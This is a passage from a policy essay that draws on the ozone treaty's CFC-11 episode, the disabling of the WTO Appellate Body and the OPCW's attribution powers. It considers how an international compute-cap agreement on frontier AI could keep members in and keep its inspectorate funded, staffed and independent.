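1 − 10 + 0.3m − 0.3(99 − m) ≥ 0,

which is true once at least 65 others have joined.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, with trade ban |
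|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −38.7 |
| 40 | −9 | −14.7 |
| 65 | −9 | 0.3 |
| 99 | −9 | 20.7 |

Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes joining a treaty with a trade ban as a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others are doing. Once everyone has joined, a country that leaves loses 20.7. But the first countries to join lose heavily, so a treaty needs a way to get past the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A treaty can also unravel for the same reason. If 40 of the 100 members left together, each of the remaining 60 would do better to leave too.

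A threat to stop trading is often a bluff, because carrying it out hurts both sides. Barrett argues that this one was credible because members would have lost production to countries outside the treaty if they hadn't been willing to act on it. According to Barrett, the threat worked so well that, as of 2008, members had never needed to carry it out. The payments to poorer countries also made the ban easier to defend, because without them it would have forced those countries to pay for a problem they had done little to cause.

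Barrett adds that a threat strong enough to keep countries in a treaty should also make them comply, because the most a member can gain by cheating is to behave like a non-member. In the 1990s, when Russia said it might miss its targets, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and the hint worked. Barrett's reasoning assumes that the other members notice the cheating. If they might not, a penalty for leaving could push a dissatisfied government to cheat in secret.

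### The CFC-11 test

The ozone treaty faced this problem after 2010, when the global ban on making CFCs took full effect. Scientists expected the amount of CFC-11 in the air to fall faster, because only old foam and equipment should still have been leaking it, but by 2013 the decline had slowed. In 2018 researchers reported that someone was probably making the gas again.

They had worked this out from measurements at 13 remote stations around the world. To find the source, other researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes brings polluted air from the mainland. They traced this air back with weather models and found that much of the extra gas came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei in eastern China. NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two global networks, gives the following estimates in its *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

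| CFC-11 emissions, in thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years, from 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 | 15 | 5 |

Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down on producers after the findings. Eastern China accounted for about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global decline in CFC-11 emissions by 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) concludes that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of timely reporting and China's response.

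The test went less well than it appears from these numbers. The public finding came about five years after the excess emissions began, and nobody has located the source of the remaining emissions because there are too few measuring stations. The illegal production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, probably in new insulating foam that will leak for years. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports continuing emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11. These emissions don't prove that anyone resumed making CFC-11, since factories may still use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material for other chemicals.

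Measurements can also reveal a problem that governments can't resolve. Since 2015, there has been far more HFC-23 in the air than countries' reported emissions can explain. The latest estimate of the gap is between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes, and the treaty's experts have found no new source that would account for it. More monitoring stations would help, but some countries that could host them worry about legal liability and control of their data.

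The treaty could withstand a five-year delay because the violation did limited damage and Beijing had little to gain by protecting the companies responsible, whose products had legal substitutes. A secret AI project could finish in a fraction of that time and would leave nothing in the air for a neighbouring country to measure.

### Why ozone was easier

CFCs had few producers and affordable substitutes. Ozone loss put every country at risk, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and the cost of preventing it was modest by comparison. CFCs also gave no country a decisive military advantage.

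Where there was no good substitute, the parties made allowances. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires, and the parties now try to make existing stocks last. HFCs, a substitute for the older gases, do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to cut HFC use by 80% by 2047. By November 2025, 169 parties had ratified it.

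Frontier AI is a harder case than CFCs were, except in its number of producers. A few companies make the leading models, and even fewer make the chips. But a more capable general model has no substitute that does the same work without the risk. A compute cap could cost far more in lost economic growth than the CFC ban did, and governments see the technology as a source of military power. They also disagree about whether the main danger is real.

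### What could an AI agreement offer?

Some of the ozone treaty's incentives have rough equivalents for AI.

| Possible benefit of membership | Whom it could keep in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and cloud computing | States that import their chips | Little hold on the United States, or on China once it makes enough chips |
| Cheap use of permitted AI systems | States without leading laboratories | Richer members have to keep paying |
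| Joint research | States with their own AI researchers | A departing state keeps what it has learned |
| Security guarantees | Allies of the great powers | Nobody can offer one to the United States or China |

Chips and cloud computing, in which customers use a distant data centre over the internet, give the members who supply them different kinds of leverage. A supplier can cut off a cloud customer in minutes, but chips in a country's own data centre keep working after it leaves the agreement. Suppliers would therefore prefer to offer cloud access, while their customers would prefer to own the chips. One compromise is to give reliable members chips that are subject to inspection and give newer members cloud access.

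Sharing the benefits of permitted AI would give countries a reason to stay, as the Multilateral Fund does in the ozone treaty. A country with no leading laboratory gives up little under a cap on training, but it may lose cheaper medicine or better schools if the cap slows progress. Members could offer it free computing time for medicine and education and pay for its inspections. Barrett warns that such payments only shift the enforcement problem, because someone then has to make rich countries pay. The latest ozone budget shows that getting them to pay is still difficult after more than three decades.

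Joint research could extend to a shared laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe treaty proposals in which only an international laboratory could train models above a compute threshold, set at 10^23 FLOP in one plan and 10^24 in another. A country that left would lose access to the strongest models. But if its scientists had worked at the laboratory, they would take home the methods to build their own. Joint research on safety alone carries less of this risk, but it also gives countries less reason to stay, since members would want outsiders to use the results too.

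Security guarantees helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had less need for nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them. A great power could similarly promise to help defend its allies against AI-enabled attacks if they stayed under the cap. Their confidence in that promise would depend on how much they trusted the alliance.

These benefits would do little to keep the United States in, because it has the leading laboratories and its companies design most of the chips. Its main reason to stay would be China's restraint. The other benefits would mostly stop third countries from undermining the bargain.

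### Can a coalition that controls chips succeed without everyone?

MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to produce up-to-date AI hardware. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips need. The chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

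The coalition would also ban its citizens and companies from helping forbidden projects anywhere, so that researchers couldn't evade the ban by moving abroad. It would refuse to import AI services from non-members. Much like the ozone treaty's trade ban, this would stop companies outside the agreement from undercutting those that bear the cost of its rules. A country that gave notice of withdrawal would have to help neutralise its large clusters before it left.

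MIRI accepts that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years. That may be too optimistic, because at the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, a project with a hundredth of the computing power it needs could close the gap in two to four years. Still, a country with few chips would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than that unless it could copy better ones from others.

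The usual reply is that cutting rivals off from advanced chips drives them to build their own supply. A country that waits until it is cut off will have no advanced chips for years, so it makes sense to start building factories as soon as a cut-off looks possible. China is already trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, though MIRI describes its progress as slow.

This reply is strongest against a coalition that leaves China out. With China inside, few outsiders would have the money and engineers to try. But if China keeps building its own chip industry as a member, the threat of losing foreign chips will weaken each year. If it stops, it will depend on supplies that Washington can restrict, as it did in November 2026. Beijing would want members to promise to withhold chips only after an agreed finding of a violation. The more firmly they promised this, the less they could use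 chips as leverage in other disputes, which some American politicians would oppose.

### Supporters and opponents at home

A government's interest in staying in an agreement also depends on who gains and loses within the country. Outside pressure can create domestic supporters for an agreement, as it did after the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002. When the World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, the EU prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods. These included citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state, and a presidential election was less than a year away. The threat gave fruit growers who had no interest in steel a reason to want their government to comply. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

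Companies that profit from an agreement are more dependable supporters. In 2022 the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, although most Republican voters had supported leaving the Paris Agreement. American manufacturers already made replacements for HFCs and wanted the amendment.

An AI agreement would create business for some companies selling monitoring equipment, audits and permitted specialised AI systems. Owners of the best existing models might also welcome a cap that made it harder for newcomers to overtake them. But these gains look small beside what the leading laboratories, their investors and chipmakers could lose. MIRI expects companies to lobby against joining because foreign competitors could undercut them, and because they would keep the profits from superintelligence while everyone shared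 the risk. It proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would give some likely opponents another career and make them more expensive for other countries to hire.

Officials can become supporters of a treaty too. The Multilateral Fund has paid for reporting systems and regulators in developing countries, so many governments now employ people whose job is to make the ozone treaty work. Delegates call themselves the "ozone family". National AI regulators and inspectors could become just as loyal to an AI agreement, though that loyalty might also make them slow to admit that a limit was no longer necessary.

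Voters may be less reliable. Finke thinks public support for limiting AI is plausible in the United States and Britain, but there is little data for most other countries. Support may also fade if the agreement works. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* observes that the disasters a successful treaty prevents never become news. A legislature can make support last longer by writing the limits into national law. A later government would then have to win a vote to repeal them, even if it could leave the treaty on its own authority.

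The length of the agreement affects how much support it gains at home. Under a five-year plan like Finke's, a company deciding whether to build a business around permitted AI would have to consider that the limits might soon end, while a laboratory that opposed the limits could just wait for the plan to run out.

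## What keeps the overseeing body capable and independent?

A treaty can give its members good reasons to stay and still fail because the body that runs it can't do its job. Under a compute cap, that body would count chips, inspect data centres and judge whether anyone had broken the rules. Even with the treaty still in force, the body could run out of money or qualified staff, lose the power to report what it finds, or come under the control of a government or company it is supposed to check.

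### Why some organisations outlive others

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organisation's design affects how long it lasts. They selected 150 international organisations from a dataset of 534, balancing the sample by region and subject and deliberately including prominent ones such as the UN and NATO. In 2014, 89 of the 150 were still operating. Another 36 had closed or become inactive, and no other body had taken over their work. New organisations had replaced 16, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and existing organisations had absorbed the other nine.

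Debre and Dijkstra counted an organisation as large if it had more than 50 permanent staff. Smaller secretariats mostly arrange meetings and translate documents, while larger ones also have their own policy experts. To measure flexibility, they checked each founding treaty for withdrawal or escape clauses, a loosely worded mandate, procedures for amendment or expiry, and majority voting.

Staff size was the main difference between the organisations that died and those that survived. In the model for the years since 1945, a large organisation's risk of dying at any given age was about 11% of a small one's (coefficient −2.22), though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 59%. Only four large organisations in the sample died. Three, including the League of Nations, ended in major political upheavals. The fourth, and the most worrying for an AI agency, was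 the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which closed because computing policy was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it.

Flexibility made no measurable difference to survival, except that organisations with majority voting were more likely to die in roughly their first ten years and less likely afterwards. Escape clauses and adjustment procedures may still be useful. About three-quarters of the organisations had clauses on amendment and withdrawal, so there were few without them to compare. A clause can also keep a treaty's limits up to date without affecting whether its secretariat survives.

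Replacement followed a different pattern. It was less likely if the founders had built strong institutions, such as courts, and more likely if members' preferences diverged. Staff size had no significant effect, perhaps because staff can often move to the new organisation.

Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large staff protects an organisation by brokering compromises, finding new tasks and raising money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for example, the agency persuaded other governments to pay more. Staff also want to protect their own jobs and pensions.

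The rival explanation is that healthy organisations grow larger. Debre and Dijkstra checked old yearbooks and found that only six organisations had grown past 50 staff, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. But powerful governments may give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra don't try to settle whether that explains the result. Their data are also weakest for the organisations that failed. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and they classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in historical sources. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small only because few of their records survive.

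Other evidence suggests that powerful members affect whether an organisation survives. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* finds that organisations last longer when their work and membership overlap with those of others. The effect is strongest where the most powerful states dominate both organisations, apparently because those states like to choose the forum that suits them. An AI agency might survive for the same reason and still be unable to restrain those states.

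### How one government disabled the trade court

The WTO has about 620 staff, so by Debre and Dijkstra's measure it should be very hard to abolish. But its highest court, the Appellate Body, has not heard an appeal since December 2019.

The WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, should have seven judges, who serve four-year terms and hear each case in groups of three. Appointing a judge requires a consensus of the WTO's members, so any government can block an appointment. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* explains that the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some judges but let others take their seats. The Trump administration left the seats empty. The court shrank as terms expired from 2017 onwards. On 11 December 2019 it no longer had the three judges it needed to hear a case, and a year later it had none.

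*Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry, sets out the American complaints. Some of the complaints were about procedure. The court missed its 90-day deadline, and judges kept working on cases after their terms had ended. Washington's larger objection was that the court treated its own rulings as precedent and created obligations that governments had never accepted. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted reforms that addressed many of these points, and a large majority of members supported them. The United States rejected them because nobody had discussed why the court had departed from its rules.

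Washington had a reasonable concern about accountability. WTO rulings take effect almost automatically, so a government that thinks the judges have exceeded their powers has few ways to correct them. Blocking appointments was one of the few that worked, but it took away appeals for everyone.

The closure of the WTO's appeals court also weakened the lower stage of the dispute system. A country that loses a case can still appeal to the court, which has no judges, and the ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over. Governments had made 26 of these "appeals into the void" by the end of March 2025.

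| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for consultations, the first step in a dispute | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes that went to a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes in which members adopted a panel's report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes that ended in a settlement, withdrawal or lapse | 11 | 20 |

Use of the system has since recovered a little, as *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) describes. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system isn't functioning. She is right that governments still bring cases and settle many of them, but they now know that the loser may be able to suspend the result indefinitely.

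In 2020 the European Union, China and others created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in 2026, the arrangement covered 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. By March 2026 it had resolved only two appeals. Okonjo-Iweala argues in the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* that its real success is members' promise not to block rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can't hear the appeals. The United States hasn't joined, so the arrangement works only among governments that already wanted a court.

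On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its appeals court, the Appellate Body. The United States refused again and recalled 56 examples of what it considers overreach (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Sumana and Van den Bossche (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025) expect the court to stay closed for years.

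Lawyers disagree about whether the other members could lawfully appoint judges by majority vote. Pan (2025), in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*, argues that they could, and suggests appointing fewer than seven so that the United States keeps some leverage for reform. Vidigal (2019), in *Living Without the Appellate Body*, calls such attempts legally fragile and politically unwarranted. Even if Pan is right about the law, the United States, the largest contributor to the WTO's budget, might ignore judges appointed against its will.

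### How chemical weapons inspectors gained the power to name attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, faced a similar obstacle and got past it. Its experts could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible, and usually named Syrian government forces. In November 2017, after it blamed government forces for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Syria's ally Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in the Security Council, according to The Trench, a disarmament website.

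No member of the OPCW has a veto. If members can't reach a consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. In June 2018 Britain, supported by 30 other countries, proposed that the inspectorate itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reports that members first rejected five amendments, each by more than three to one. They then passed the proposal by 82 votes to 24, according to DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018). That was 77% of the votes cast but fewer than half of the 193 members, because many abstained or stayed away.

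Russia objected that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW" (AOL, *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure*, 2018). In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the Russian delegate accused the proposal's supporters of politicising the organisation and warned that they would divide it. That November, Russia and China opposed the budget that would pay for the new work and lost by 99 votes to 27.

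The new team published its first findings in April 2020, holding the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. A year later, members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any country. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the penalty as largely symbolic. President Bashar al-Assad's government still didn't reveal its hidden weapons. It had declared 26 sites when it joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more.

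Inspectors gained access after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's voting rights (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, this was the first time since 2014 that it had confirmed the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria.

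The vote kept the inspectorate able to report what it found, but Syria disarmed because its government changed. An AI inspectorate with the same power could publish evidence of a forbidden training run over a member's objections. That would help only if other governments acted on the evidence faster than they did in Syria.

### Protective rules and their price

An AI agreement could borrow from both cases, but every rule that protects an inspectorate from its members also makes it harder for those members to correct the inspectorate's mistakes.

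| Rule | What it prevents | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No single member can block an appointment | One government emptying the body by doing nothing | Members lose a check on officials who exceed their powers |
| Members pay several years in advance | A large contributor threatening to withhold money before a finding | Waste and poor work take longer to punish |
| A two-thirds majority decides on staff, budgets and investigations | A violator or its ally vetoing an inquiry | A powerful state that loses the vote may stop cooperating |
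| Inspectors publish facts and governments decide on penalties | Diplomats rewriting an inconvenient finding | A violation that everyone knows about may go unpunished |
| Officials can't move directly to or from the companies they oversee | Inspectors favouring a past or future employer | The body can recruit from a smaller pool of experts |

Longer terms would make it slower to disable a court by blocking appointments. If seven judges have evenly spaced four-year terms and the court needs three, blocking every appointment disables it once five seats are empty, after about 5/7 × 4 = 2.9 years. That is close to the two and a half years it took at the WTO. With ten-year terms it would take about 7.1 years, longer than one American presidential term but shorter than two. A better safeguard is to fill vacancies by default. If member governments couldn't agree on a candidate within, say, 60 days,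 they would draw one by lot from a list they had approved in advance. They should also be able to overturn a legal interpretation by a large majority, so that a government with a real grievance has an alternative to disabling the court.

If the two-member Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty also had to appoint the Director-General by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could leave the post vacant. A default that fills the post when the two disagree can solve this. Majority voting can't, because a majority of two members is both of them.

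If an agreement had more members, majority voting would suit some decisions better than others. Russia could lose the vote on Syria and stay in the OPCW because the decision didn't threaten its own security. But the level of a compute cap could threaten American or Chinese security. An agreement could therefore let a two-thirds majority open investigations and approve budgets, but require the consent of both the United States and China to change the cap.

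A fee on AI chips could fund the inspectorate, so its budget would not depend on a yearly vote. Charging $10 a year for each of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would raise about $200 million. But an inspectorate that relied on this fee would lose income whenever members reduced the number of chips, and so have a reason to oppose stricter limits. A fixed budget with a reserve covering two or three years would avoid that, though governments would have to pay for the reserve first.

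Separating facts from penalties is difficult. An inspector can report that a cluster performed 3 × 10^24 operations, but whether these were one forbidden run or several permitted ones may depend on how the treaty defines a run, and governments will treat that as a political question. The treaty should settle as many of these definitions as possible in advance. Where experts still disagree, the inspectorate could publish both views, as courts publish dissents. This would make the report less decisive, but a government would find it harder to dismiss the whole finding as the work of one side.

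### Experts, access and excessive power

An AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the industry it oversees. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Britain's AI institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, yet it has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some experts will therefore accept much less money for work they think matters. An inspectorate of a few hundred people might find enough of them, but it would struggle to keep them if companies tried hard to hire them away.

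An overseeing body can be captured even if nobody takes a bribe. An inspector who hopes to join a laboratory in two years has reason not to offend it. The usual remedy is a waiting period between the two jobs, but this is harder on experts in AI than in slower fields, because a year away from frontier work may leave them badly out of date. The inspectorate could pay former inspectors during the waiting period. It could also give its judges long terms and its technical staff shorter ones, so that its knowledge stays current and its rulings don't depend on people who are about to leave.

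Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, point out that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, while international institutions lack technical capacity and enforcement power. They want companies to expand trusted channels for sharing information with governments. But if access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it after a critical report, and inspectors who know this may soften their findings. Under a compute cap, national law could instead make access a condition of running any large cluster. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China could accept outside access to models' parameters and training, and think the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements, so both governments would have to change their positions first.

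The inspectorate may also depend on companies for its tools. It will probably need AI systems to read code and logs, and the best ones come from the laboratories it inspects. Comparing answers from several suppliers' models would help, but the models could still miss the same problems.

A strong inspectorate could also become dangerous. Suppose one agency could enter any data centre, read every company's code, switch off chips and run the only laboratory allowed to train the most capable models. Its leaders, or a government that had placed loyal people in it, could use those powers against everyone else, and the members would have no comparable AI to resist with. The dispute over the Appellate Body shows how seriously governments take much smaller expansions of power. An agreement could reduce the danger by giving the laboratory, the inspectors and control over the chips to separate bodies,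 each with outside auditors. This would make the agreement slower and more expensive to run, and give an obstructive government more opportunities to delay it.

A deadlock should therefore affect different powers differently. Inspections could continue unless members voted to stop them, so that no government could end them by refusing to act. Orders to shut down a data centre could lapse unless members renewed them, like the thirty-day emergency limits in MIRI's draft. But if the council were divided, a dangerous training run might resume on the thirty-first day, and inspectors could only watch.
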